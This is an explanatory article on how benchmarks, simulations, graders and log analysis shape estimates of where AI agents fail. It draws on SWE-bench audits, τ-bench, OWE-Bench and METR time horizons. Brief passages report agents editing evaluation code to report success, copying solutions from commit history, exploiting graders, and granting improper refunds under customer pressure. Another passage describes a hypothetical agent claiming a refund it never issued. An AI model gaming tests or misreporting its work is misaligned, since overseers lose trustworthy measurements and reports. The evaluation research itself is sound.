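# How the choice of test changes estimates of where AI agents fail

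## What a failure boundary is and how a test estimates it

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a shop's order database, to complete a task over several steps. Developers, customers and regulators want to know where the boundary lies between the tasks an agent completes and the tasks it fails, and they estimate it by testing. They can use fixed suites of benchmark tasks, simulated customers and workplaces, deliberate searches for failures, trials on real work, or records of ordinary use. Different kinds of test can give different estimates for the same agent, and only some of that disagreement is statistical noise. Separating the noise from the rest requires a fairly precise account of what the boundary is and how a test estimates it.

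An online shop might use an agent to handle product returns. A customer writes that a pair of shoes does not fit and asks for a refund. The language model reads the message and decides what to do next. The software around the model, called the harness, gives it the conversation and the shop's policy, carries out the look-ups and refunds it requests, and feeds the results back until the conversation ends. "Agent" means the model and the harness together. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that do digital work, defines it the same way. Changing the harness therefore changes the agent, even if the model stays the same.

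To test this agent, an evaluator writes a task with a starting situation and a condition for success. For example, the customer bought the shoes 20 days ago, the policy allows returns within 30 days, and success means that the order database ends up with one refund of the right amount. Each run at the task is an attempt. A grader, which may be a program, a model or a person, decides whether the attempt succeeded. The log is the full record of the attempt, including every message, tool call and intermediate result. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes nearly the same scheme but calls an attempt a "trial" and a log a "transcript".

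Anthropic also distinguishes an agent's final message from the state in which it leaves the world. An agent can tell the customer that a refund is on its way without having issued one, and a grader that checks only the final message will then record a false pass. Anthropic also describes a false fail, in which Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer did. Evaluators catch such errors by reading logs. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes software that helps evaluators check large numbers of logs for cheating and measurement faults.

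### The chance of success, the boundary and the failure rate

Give the agent the same return request a hundred times and it may succeed on 93 of them. Turning down a model's deliberate randomness does not cure this. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on every task, with the randomness setting at zero wherever the model allowed it, and still found that agents able to solve a task often failed to solve it again. So the basic quantity is a probability. Let x stand for the conditions of a task: how many items the customer is returning, how clearly they write, how old the order is. Then p(x) is the chance that the agent succeeds in one attempt under conditions x. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) defines *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026)

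 p(x) in this way for one agent under one limit on the number of steps, so a longer limit may give a different p(x) for the same task.

The failure boundary at level t is the set of conditions at which the chance of success equals t:

B(t) = { x : p(x) = t }

If only one condition varies, the boundary is a point. For example, if an agent handles one-item returns almost every time, six-item returns half the time, and ten-item returns almost never, its 50% boundary is at six items. With two varying conditions the boundary is a curve, and with more it is a surface. *Where Success Breaks* (2026) applies the same idea within a single attempt by a robot. There, the boundary is the set of states from which the robot's chance of finishing in the remaining steps has dropped to a small stated level.

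The failure rate is a different quantity. It is the average of 1 − p(x) over a task distribution, meaning a stated mix of tasks and conditions. If a share w of the tasks falls in each group of conditions, then

failure rate = Σ w × (1 − p)

An average like this doesn't show whether an agent fails the same tasks each time. Suppose one agent always fails the same 10% of tasks and completes the rest, while another has a 10% chance of failing any task. Both have a failure rate of 10%. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency as the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. The predictable agent scores 1 and the erratic one 0.64. The shop could give a person the tasks that the predictable agent always fails, but it couldn't tell in advance which tasks the erratic agent would fail.

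To find a boundary, an evaluator varies one condition, runs attempts at several values and fits a curve. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, did this with simulated driving agents, which are not language models with tools but pose the same measurement problem. They parked two cars on either side of a road, narrowed the gap in steps, and fitted a logistic curve,

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − x*)))

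where x is the width of the gap, β sets how steeply success rises and x* is the width at which it reaches one half. The fit can break down. If an agent fails at every width below some value and passes at every width above it, the data say nothing about steepness, and Bulat and colleagues report the bracket between the two neighbouring widths instead. If success never crosses one half in the tested range, they report no boundary at all.

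*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses the same half-way point for language models. Its scales rate each question's demands from 0 upwards, for instance its demand for knowledge of natural science. A model's ability is the demand level at which it has a 50% chance of success, so a model with an ability of 4.3 can still fail questions below that level. The definition also assumes that the question's other demands are lower, so it doesn't cover cases such as an agent failing a scientifically easy task because the instructions are muddled.

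One agent therefore has many boundaries. Evaluators often estimate the boundary for task length by fitting the agent's success rate against the time a skilled person would need. There is another boundary for ambiguity, since the returns agent may handle "order 4471, wrong size" but fail on "the blue ones I got for my sister". A third is for hostile input, where the agent might fail when a customer pastes in a convincing but fake approval from a manager. These conditions interact, so a task-length boundary measured on clear, friendly requests may not hold for vague or hostile ones.

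Where the failure boundary lies depends as much on the required level of reliability as on the conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, yet unacceptable when nobody reviews its work. Requiring repeated success is stricter. In Anthropic's example, an agent with a 75% chance of success per attempt has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

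### A worked example

Suppose the returns agent's tasks fall into three bands of difficulty, and its chance of success is the same for every task within a band. A benchmark is weighted towards hard tasks because easy ones do little to distinguish good agents from better ones, but customers mostly send easy requests.

| Band | Chance of success | Share of benchmark | Share of deployed use |
|---|---|---|---|
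| Easy | 95% | 20% | 70% |
| Medium | 70% | 40% | 25% |
| Hard | 30% | 40% | 5% |

On the benchmark, the agent's success rate is 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 59%. In deployment, it is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 85.5%. The failure rate drops from 41% to 14.5%, although the agent and its failure boundary are unchanged. If success rates change linearly between the bands, the 50% point is halfway from medium to hard under both mixes, and the 90% point is a fifth of the way from easy to medium.

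Gaps of this size occur in published results. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) reports a median failure rate across agents of 27.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, and 76.7% on CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents must reproduce the computations in published research. The benchmarks did not all test the same agents, so differences in the tasks may not explain the whole gap.

If the grader also passes 10% of failed attempts, the measured success rate in each band rises from p to p + 0.1 × (1 − p), which gives 95.5% for easy tasks, 73% for medium and 37% for hard. The measured curve then crosses 50% at (73 − 50) / (73 − 37), or about 0.64 of the way from medium to hard, while the true curve crosses at 0.50. At the measured boundary, the agent's true success rate is about 44%. The easy band hardly changes because it contains few failures, and the error is largest in the hard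 band, where the agent fails most often.

If the same grader also failed 10% of successful attempts, the measured rate would be 0.1 + 0.8p. The 50% boundary would not move, because the two errors cancel there. But the measured rate in the easy band would be 86%, so the agent would seem to have no 90% boundary in the tested range.

### Five things that a test method fixes

Anyone who designs a test of the returns agent makes five choices, sometimes without noticing. The first is the task distribution. The second is the environment, which may be a copy of the order database with twelve clean records or the real database with its duplicates and outages. The third is who or what the agent deals with, which may be a script, a language model playing the customer, or a real customer with a complaint. The fourth is the running conditions, which include the harness, the limits on time and steps, and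 the number of tries. The fifth is the grader, which may check the database, read the log, or ask the customer.

These choices affect different parts of the calculation. The task distribution changes the weights w. The environment, the people and systems around the agent, and the running conditions change p(x) itself, so a test that alters them measures a different curve. The grader distorts the measurement of p(x) without changing p(x).

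In practice the separation is less clean, because evaluators never record every condition that matters. The label "hard" may mean different things in two benchmarks, in which case a change of task mix also moves the fitted boundary. *WorldFailBench* (2026) measures differences within the environment by taking pairs of nearby conditions between which a robot's success rate changes and checking whether a learned simulation reproduces the direction and size of the change.

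Xu and colleagues conclude that a score can be interpreted only alongside the tasks and procedure that produced it. In an extreme case reported by Anthropic, Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, then 95% after a researcher fixed grading faults and unclear tasks and switched to a less restrictive harness.

### Bias and sampling noise

A test uses a limited number of tasks, and another draw would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of similar tasks. For pass-or-fail scores with an observed success rate s on n independent tasks, the standard error, which measures the typical size of the sampling error, is

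SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

and a 95% confidence interval is s ± 1.96 × SE. If evaluators repeated the whole test many times with fresh tasks, about 95% of the intervals they computed this way would contain the population's true average. For the returns agent, a score of 59% on 100 benchmark tasks has an interval from roughly 49% to 69%. With 1,000 tasks it narrows to between 56% and 62%.

Neither interval comes near 85.5%. Bias is the difference between the average result of a test repeated endlessly and the quantity someone wants to know. Adding tasks narrows the interval but does not reduce the bias. The 59% figure is an unbiased estimate of success on the benchmark's own mix, but it is 26.5 points too low as an estimate of success with the shop's customers. The careless grader also introduces bias. It raises the expected benchmark score to 63.1%, and with 1,000 tasks the interval around that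 figure runs from about 60% to 66%, which excludes the true value of 59%.

Miller separates noise into variation in difficulty between tasks and variation between attempts at the same task. Repeating attempts reduces only the second. In the three-band example, 100 benchmark tasks with one attempt each give a standard error of 4.9 points. Four attempts per task reduce it to 3.3, but getting it below 2.5 requires more tasks, no matter how many times each is attempted.

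The formula also assumes that tasks are independent, but often they are not. Miller recalculated the standard error for DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, and found that it tripled once he accounted for this grouping. Agent tests have this problem too, since twenty tasks that share one faulty database can all fail together.

An evaluator should count the choice of tasks as noise if the claim extends beyond those tasks. NIST's *New Report* on statistical models for AI evaluation, from February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider set of similar questions. Estimates for the wider set have a wider uncertainty interval, so two models may differ significantly on the benchmark while the evidence for any difference beyond it is too weak. Claims about where an agent fails are nearly always about the wider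 set. But even that set contains only questions *similar* to those in the benchmark, and an evaluator cannot use a statistical model to establish that customers' requests belong to it.

### Failing a task and doing something wrong

So far "failure" has meant that the agent did not complete the task, but agents can also do things they should not, such as issuing a refund when the right result is no refund. If the returns agent cannot find the order, it has failed through inability. If it finds the order and refunds a stranger without checking their identity, it has harmed the shop more than it would have by leaving an email unanswered. A grader that checks only the database would still pass the attempt, because the database shows a correct refund.

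Bulat and colleagues make this distinction in their curves. Commitment is the chance that a driving agent attempts the gap, and competence is the chance that it gets through without contact. Where commitment exceeds competence, the agent keeps attempting gaps it can no longer get through. The usual driving score obscures this because it multiplies progress along the route by a penalty for infractions. When the gap was too narrow for the car, an agent called SimLingo hit the obstacle in all 12 runs and averaged 52.2 points, while TFv6 stopped correctly in all 12 and averaged 39.1.

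Their alternative, decision accuracy, averages how often an agent passes cleanly when it can pass with how often it stops when it can't. An agent that always stops scores one half, and one that always goes scores at most one half. They also tested a warehouse robot. Two retrained versions of it passed more gaps cleanly but no longer stopped at any blocked ones, so a test with only passable gaps would have shown only the improvement.

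For language-model agents, Rabanser and colleagues measured the two kinds of failure separately on τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark. They graded task success and also used a language model to check the logs for breaches such as unauthorised changes, wrong amounts and missing identity checks. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach. The newest models had markedly fewer breaches overall, though the count depends on how the language model classified the logs. The researchers left safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% would look fine on average.

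### The main kinds of test

A benchmark suite runs the agent on a fixed collection of tasks and usually grades the results automatically. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* calls such suites useful when time, expertise or money is short, but acknowledges that they can't serve every purpose of evaluation. A simulation replaces the customer, the workplace or the physical world with a model of it. A failure search looks for conditions under which the agent fails, instead of sampling from a mix of tasks as a benchmark does. It is usually called red teaming when people search by attacking the system. A live trial gives the agent planned work on real tasks, with real systems or people. Records of deployed use show what happened after release, but only what somebody noticed and wrote down.

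A pilot by NIST (2025) tested the same applications with three of these approaches, namely prepared prompts, red teaming, and field testing by people using them in realistic settings. The applications were chatbots, not agents in the full sense, and NIST presents the scores as examples. Risk was scored out of 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. On average across the five questions that annotators answered for both prepared prompts and field testing, a meal planner scored 6.3 with prepared prompts and 2.8 in the field, while a chatbot meant to discuss television without spoilers scored 2.3 and 2.9. The meal planner had only eight prepared prompts, which included requests for nut-free hamburgers, hamburgers for a coeliac patient, and hamburgers "the more raw, the better".

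## Benchmark suites and their graders

SWE-bench Verified is a suite of 500 software repair tasks. Several groups have checked its grades by hand, so it shows both how people build a benchmark and how its scores can mislead. The tasks come from SWE-bench, which dates from 2023. Each began as an issue, a report of a fault in a project's code, on the code-sharing site GitHub. A programmer had already resolved the issue with a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers can accept or send back. The agent receives the project's code and the text of the issue and has to produce a patch that resolves it, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*.

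The grader is a set of tests, short programs that run parts of the code and check the results. Some fail on the old code and should pass once a patch has fixed the issue. The others already pass and should keep passing, which catches repairs that break something else. The agent sees none of the tests, and a problem counts as passed only if every test passes. This grading takes few resources and is repeatable. However, the tests come from the original pull request and were written to check one known repair, while the suite uses them to judge any repair an agent submits.

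OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified in 2024 because the original tests rejected some correct repairs and many issues were too vague to act on. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, with three reviewing each, and OpenAI kept 500. By February 2026 the best score had reached 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

### Task validity and outcome validity

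A pass is evidence of a skill only if the benchmark has what *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calls task validity and outcome validity. A task is valid if an agent can solve it when, and only when, it has the skill that the designers want to test. An outcome is valid if the grade is positive when, and only when, the agent has succeeded. The returns task lacks task validity if the test copy of the shop's order database has lost the customer's order, because no amount of skill will help. If the agent issues the right refund but the grader rejects it over the wording of a note, the grading lacks outcome validity.

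Zhu and colleagues turned the two conditions into a checklist and applied it to ten popular agent benchmarks. They found flaws in task validity in seven, flaws in outcome validity in seven, and weaknesses in reporting in all ten. They chose the benchmarks for their popularity and to cover different skills, so the counts may not hold for less prominent ones.

In the airline part of τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark, an agent can pass some tasks by doing nothing. Some customers ask for things the airline's policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the correct result is an unchanged booking. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 38% of the tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. The grader read the database correctly, but an agent can leave a booking unchanged without knowing any airline policy, so a correct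 final state is poor evidence of skill on these tasks. An evaluator who plotted success by type of request would wrongly conclude that the empty-response agent can handle forbidden requests.

Several other suites overstated what agents could do. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a set of software jobs, without completing any of them. KernelBench asks agents to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors, and compares each kernel's output with a reference program's on automatically generated inputs. These inputs covered too few cases, so the suite overstated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points. For example, one common function returns zero for every negative number, so a test that uses only negative numbers will pass a kernel that always returns zero. WebArena, which tests agents on websites, overstated performance by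 5.2% because it matched agents' answers too loosely to the expected text.

Graders can also understate an agent's performance. OSWorld tests agents that operate a desktop computer. Its grader for tasks in the Chrome browser used selectors, which are addresses for finding elements in a web page, and some of them had broken. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites the same audit's finding that the broken selectors understated performance on the Chrome tasks by 28%. Grader errors alone can therefore make an agent look worse than it is on one suite and better than it is on another.

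### Checking SWE-bench's grades by hand

In a March 2026 study, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared SWE-bench Verified's tests with the judgment of the people who maintain the code. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the suite's twelve projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 agent-written patches for 95 issues. The agents ran on five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted each patch or requested changes, giving a main reason for any request.

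Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR measured how often they would reject a patch that was good enough. It mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by this baseline, so an agent whose patches were accepted on 34% of issues would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the tests' score was on average 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers', with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. According to METR, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

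The adjustment is less certain than the standard error suggests. With only 47 human patches, the 95% interval around the 68% baseline runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's calculation leaves out this uncertainty. Based on the two published gaps, a baseline of 55% would shrink the adjusted gap to roughly 16 points, and one of 81% would widen it to about 30. The gap is real, but its size is fairly uncertain. Dividing by the baseline also assumes that maintainers reject good patches by agents as often as good patches by people.

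Whether a rejected patch counts as a false pass depends partly on why the maintainers rejected it. The mildest reason was code quality, which covered verbose code and code that ignored the project's conventions. Some patches broke other parts of the project, and some didn't fix the issue at all. The mix varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches from it that passed without fixing the issue. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than the Anthropic models. A clumsy patch that works is a correct pass if success means working code, but a false pass if success means a patch that the project will accept. The agent's failure boundary differs between these definitions, and the tests can only assess whether the code works. METR also tried counting a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it more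 than 80% of the way to acceptance. Scores under this more lenient criterion were still roughly half of the test scores.

METR also found what it calls weak evidence that scores from maintainers are rising more slowly than scores from the tests. The difference was 9.6 points a year (standard error 5.5), which is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. It shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when METR kept only models that were the best available at their release. On scikit-learn alone, scores from maintainers rose faster.

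METR does not claim to have found the limit of what agents can do, because each agent had one attempt and could not respond to a reviewer, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the patch. METR also expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems. The review wasn't fully realistic, since the maintainers lacked the automatic checks that usually run on a pull request, the issues were old, and some reviewers may have recognised the human patches. The study covers one suite and one harness, and its newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is from 2025.

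METR spent nearly all its effort on patches that had passed the tests. It counted any patch that failed as one the maintainers would reject, and checked this on 31 failed patches for 27 issues. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue. OpenAI's February 2026 audit seems to contradict this finding. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found that 59.4% of the problems had flaws serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible, even for a very capable person.

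Most of these flaws were tests that required too much. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a specific implementation detail. For one repair to pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests run. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the issue didn't ask for. One pull request to sympy, a mathematics library, had fixed three separate issues. The suite's problem describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so agents often failed despite making the requested repair. The remaining flawed problems, 5.1% of those audited, had other faults.

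The two results conflict less than they appear to. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, and such a sample is bound to contain a disproportionate share of problems with impossible tests. The 59.4% rate therefore can't be applied to the whole suite. It represents 82 of the 138 problems audited, or about 16% of all 500, and the other 362 were not checked. METR's check did not focus on the hardest cases in this way, and its result of one issue in 27 comes from a sample so small that the true rate could be as high as 19%. OpenAI's reviewers also asked whether the tests could reject a correct repair, whereas METR's maintainers judged whether the tests had rejected the specific correct repair under review.

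Flawed tests matter more as agents improve. An agent that scores 80.9% fails about 96 problems. If those included all 82 problems with flawed tests, most of its recorded failures would be on flawed problems, and the apparent limits of its ability would mainly reflect the tests.

But OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. One was a repair to Django, a web framework, where the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it knew about the parameter from Django's release notes. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models over 15 turns to try to get them to recall the suite's contents. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the human repair or specific details of the problem statement for some tasks. Evaluators call this contamination,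 meaning that the model was trained on the test material. On SWE-bench Verified, contamination inflates scores while the strict tests depress them, and an evaluator cannot work out the net effect from the score.

OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer suite, SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation after its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the suite's 731 public tasks are broken. This estimate covers the whole public set, so it is a better guide to the suite's overall quality than the 59.4% figure is for SWE-bench Verified. An independent auditor reviewed every task and judged 15–24% of them unsolvable (*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*). The two audits may have used different criteria, since a task can be broken without being unsolvable.

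SWE-bench Pro had false passes too. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the suite from its model rankings. It had found some models copying the solution from the project's commit history, the record of past changes to the code.

### Grading on cases the agent has not seen

SWE-bench keeps its tests hidden from the agent, but in some other suites, agents can check their work against the same cases that decide the score. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) measures how much difference this makes. The suite has 26 engineering tasks written by specialists, such as designing an electric aircraft or speeding up a database, with 4 to 18 hours for each. The agent develops and tests its work on one set of cases, and the grader scores the finished work on hidden cases. Each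 task is scored on a continuous scale, where 0% is the level of the solution the agent starts from and 100% is an estimate of the best attainable result.

Cole and colleagues ran 14 models eight times on every task. For 21 of the tasks, they could score the cases provided to the agents and the hidden cases with the same formula. Scores averaged 18 points higher on the provided cases (95% interval 16.0 to 19.3). Grading on those cases would have given the three strongest models an average of 64 instead of 48.

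The order of the models barely changed, except that Gemini 4 Argon scored 35 points higher on the provided cases and would have moved up from eighth place to fifth. In one task, agents write a program that rebuilds three-dimensional parts from drawings. Argon's best attempt reproduced both example parts perfectly but scored 0.14 and 0.00 out of 1 on two hidden parts of the same kinds.

The size of the gap depends on how the hidden cases differ from the provided ones. It averaged 10.6 points where both came from the same source, and 23.8 where the designers had deliberately made them different. In two tasks, which test whether a solution carries over to new machines or new regions, scores on the provided cases were 67 to 70 points too high. Without these two tasks, the average gap falls from 18 points to 12. The 18-point average therefore can't be used to correct scores on another suite.

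Cole and colleagues gave each model the logs of its own runs and asked it to predict its scores. All 14 models overestimated their scores on the hidden cases, by 21 points on average. When the models gave a range that should have contained the true score 80% of the time, it did so in 55% of runs. They predicted that their scores would be 5.5 points lower on the hidden cases than on the provided ones, which was less than a third of the actual drop.

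More checking didn't help much, because the agents checked against the same narrow set of cases. In an experiment on two tasks, agents that had finished their work got an extra hour. Some were told to test every change on the provided cases and to keep the original if no change did better. They held back more changes than the others but scored no higher. Similarly, a returns agent that tests its own refund script on twelve clean customer records wouldn't learn how the script handles duplicate orders, however many times it repeated the test.

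OWE-Bench's low scores come from tasks selected for being hard. Cole and colleagues rejected a task if an agent built on a leading model averaged two-thirds of the way from the starting level to the estimated best. They kept 26 of the roughly 400 candidates that had passed automatic checks. The best model scored 54.6% overall on these tasks, and the researchers make no claim about ordinary engineering. Cheating had little effect on the results. The researchers read every log and found attempts to exploit the task or grader in 38 of 2,912 runs, none of which changed a model's rank.

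### Whether errors multiply

A single score can suffer from bad tasks, unrealistic simulated customers and a poor grader all at once. Caban proposes a formula for the combined effect:

V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

Each V runs from 0 to 1. V₁ measures how closely the tasks match an ideal sample of the skill, V₂ how closely results with simulated users match results with real ones, and V₃ how far the grades agree with an independent reference, after correcting for chance agreement. If an evaluation loses 30% of its validity to the tasks, 20% to the simulation and 25% to the grading, the formula gives an overall validity of 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42, a loss of more than half. The formula assumes that the layers fail independently, and Caban presents it as a conceptual bound without a proof.

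The result depends heavily on that assumption. If each V is the share of tasks that a layer handles properly, and the faults are independent, 42% of tasks escape all three faults. If the same tasks tend to have every fault, as many as 70% could escape. If no task has more than one fault, only 25% escape. So 42% is a ceiling only when the faults are independent or tend to fall on different tasks.

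Caban argues that when models from one company write the tasks, play the users and grade the results, their shared biases make the separate estimates too optimistic. On this argument, the true validity may be even lower than the formula suggests, and the product still holds as an upper limit. Caban may well be right about the estimates, but under this simple reading the product isn't a guaranteed upper limit, because shared biases could also concentrate the faults on the same tasks.

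In SWE-bench Verified, contamination and bad tests interact. OpenAI found that models trained on a problem were more likely to pass it because they had information that its vague description left out. A strict test therefore fails a good agent that has never seen the problem and passes one that was trained on it. Multiplying one number for contamination by another for test quality would miss this interaction. It would also ignore the direction of errors, even though false passes and false fails can partly offset each other in a score.

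The formula's inputs are also questionable. For τ-bench, Caban sets V₁ at 0.62 because the do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks, but pairs it with a V₂ measured on the retail tasks. For SWE-bench, Caban sets V₁ at 0.59 because extra tests changed 41% of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. Zhu and colleagues report that 24% of the top 50 places were incorrect, which would make V₁ 0.76. They also cite a finding that wrong patches could pass on 5.2% of the tasks, which would make V₁ about 0.95. These figures measure different things, and the formula includes no rule for choosing among them. Caban acknowledges the related problem that most of the V₁ values come from what Zhu and colleagues classed as grading faults.

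V₃ often can't be measured, because measuring agreement requires two graders who could disagree, and a fixed program always grades the same answer the same way. In Caban's example, a grader that looks for the word "Paris" in answers to a question about the capital of France would accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time. For this reason, Caban doesn't calculate a total for any of the paper's five benchmark set-ups. The formula is a useful warning that moderate faults can add up to a serious one, but it can't be used to correct a reported score.

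### What the logs reveal

To correct a score, an evaluator has to find out which attempts the faults affected, usually by reading logs. For *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read hundreds of logs from well-known suites and collected reports from other evaluators. They found that some scores were too high because cybersecurity agents had looked up the answers to their challenges in online blogs or changed the evaluation code so that it reported success. Other errors made scores too low. Errors in using tools accounted for more than half of the failed tasks in some evaluations, and a scoring bug in the HCAST suite had understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%.

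The main example is again τ-bench's airline tasks, this time with 13 models. The researchers began with tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which the more capable agents did worse, since both patterns suggest a fault in the task. Two language models then read the full logs and judged whether each attempt deserved to pass, without knowing how the suite had graded it. The researchers checked every flagged task themselves. They found faults in 25 of the 50 airline tasks. In nine, the expected answer contradicted the airline's policy. In eight, the instructions to the simulated customer were ambiguous. The other eight had errors in the database or the grading.

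Removing those 25 tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent passed five times out of five from 20.8% to 40.0%. These averages imply that agents passed only about 1.6% of the faulty tasks five times out of five. Almost all the errors in those tasks were false fails, which is what a search that starts with tasks that nearly every agent failed should find. Such a search is less likely to find tasks that agents pass too easily, such as those that reward doing nothing. The 40.0% is probably closer to the truth than the 20.8%, but it is not free of error.

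Reading logs is a kind of grading and can go wrong in the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues recommend that evaluators decide beforehand what they are looking for, check that the log contains everything the agent saw, and compare the language model's labels with human ones on logs not used to write the instructions. They also advise counting a behaviour separately in passed and failed attempts. If nearly all the cheating happens in failed attempts, it has hardly inflated the score. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) sets out a similar procedure, using logs from 40 cybersecurity challenges to check whether the evaluation worked as intended.

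Some researchers would rather improve benchmarks than analyse logs, arguing that the logs would reveal little if tasks and graders were properly specified. Kirgis and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that anyone can foresee every shortcut an agent will find in a long task. SWE-bench Verified supports their doubt, since OpenAI found at least 82 flawed problems even after three engineers had reviewed every one. A more practical objection is that language models are unreliable judges, and that using them to read very long logs may cost more than running extra tasks. Defenders of log analysis reply that spotting one kind of behaviour in a finished log is much easier than completing the task, and that reading a few logs closely is worth more than additional runs. This seems reasonable for a suite where half the tasks are faulty, because extra runs would only measure the wrong quantity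 more precisely, but it is less obvious for a suite that evaluators have already cleaned up.

Logs can also reveal differences between agents that a sound grader scores alike. In 13 of the 25 airline tasks without faults, a simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's policy. Kirgis and colleagues counted how often each agent gave in and granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores for passing a task in all five attempts, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

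## How task length, scoring rules and running conditions move the boundary

Even with sound tasks and a sound grader, a test suite produces only a list of passes and failures. To turn that list into a boundary, an evaluator has to choose a measure of difficulty, a required success rate, a rule for doubtful attempts and a limit on how long the agent may work. The best-known boundary for AI agents is METR's time horizon, which measures difficulty by task length. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and has since published enough about its method to show how much each choice can change the result.

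### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the task length at which an agent succeeds at a stated rate. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, not the agent, which is usually several times faster on tasks it completes.

METR first times people doing the tasks. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to work as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person one hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. For some tasks it has no reliable human times and uses an expert's estimate instead. The people start each task without background knowledge, so a two-hour task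 is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

The agent then attempts every task in the suite several times, typically six or eight, within a limit on tokens and time. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.) Each attempt counts as a pass or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, much like the one for driving agents and narrow gaps, but with the logarithm of task length in place of the width of the gap. If t is the length of the task, h the 50% horizon and β the slope,

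p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Solving for the length at which the chance of success is q gives the horizon at any other level of reliability:

horizon at q = h × (1/q − 1)^(1/β)

In a March analysis of its own model, METR (2026) explains that it gives less weight to tasks that are variants of one another. It weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. To get a confidence interval, METR redraws families, tasks and attempts at random many times and refits the curve each time.

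An agent with a two-hour horizon has an even chance on two-hour tasks on average, but it may always complete some and never complete others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original suite. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Task length therefore leaves out much of what makes a task hard for an agent. The kind of work matters even more. In January notes on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) says that horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks.

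### From 50% to higher reliability

In March 2026, METR's standard fit gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Those two values determine the slope:

β = ln 4 / ln(719 / 70) ≈ 0.6

Each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by about 0.41, which cuts the odds by about a third. On this curve, the model succeeds on 60% of six-hour tasks, 50% of twelve-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. The curve is so shallow that raising the required success rate from 50% to 60% halves the horizon.

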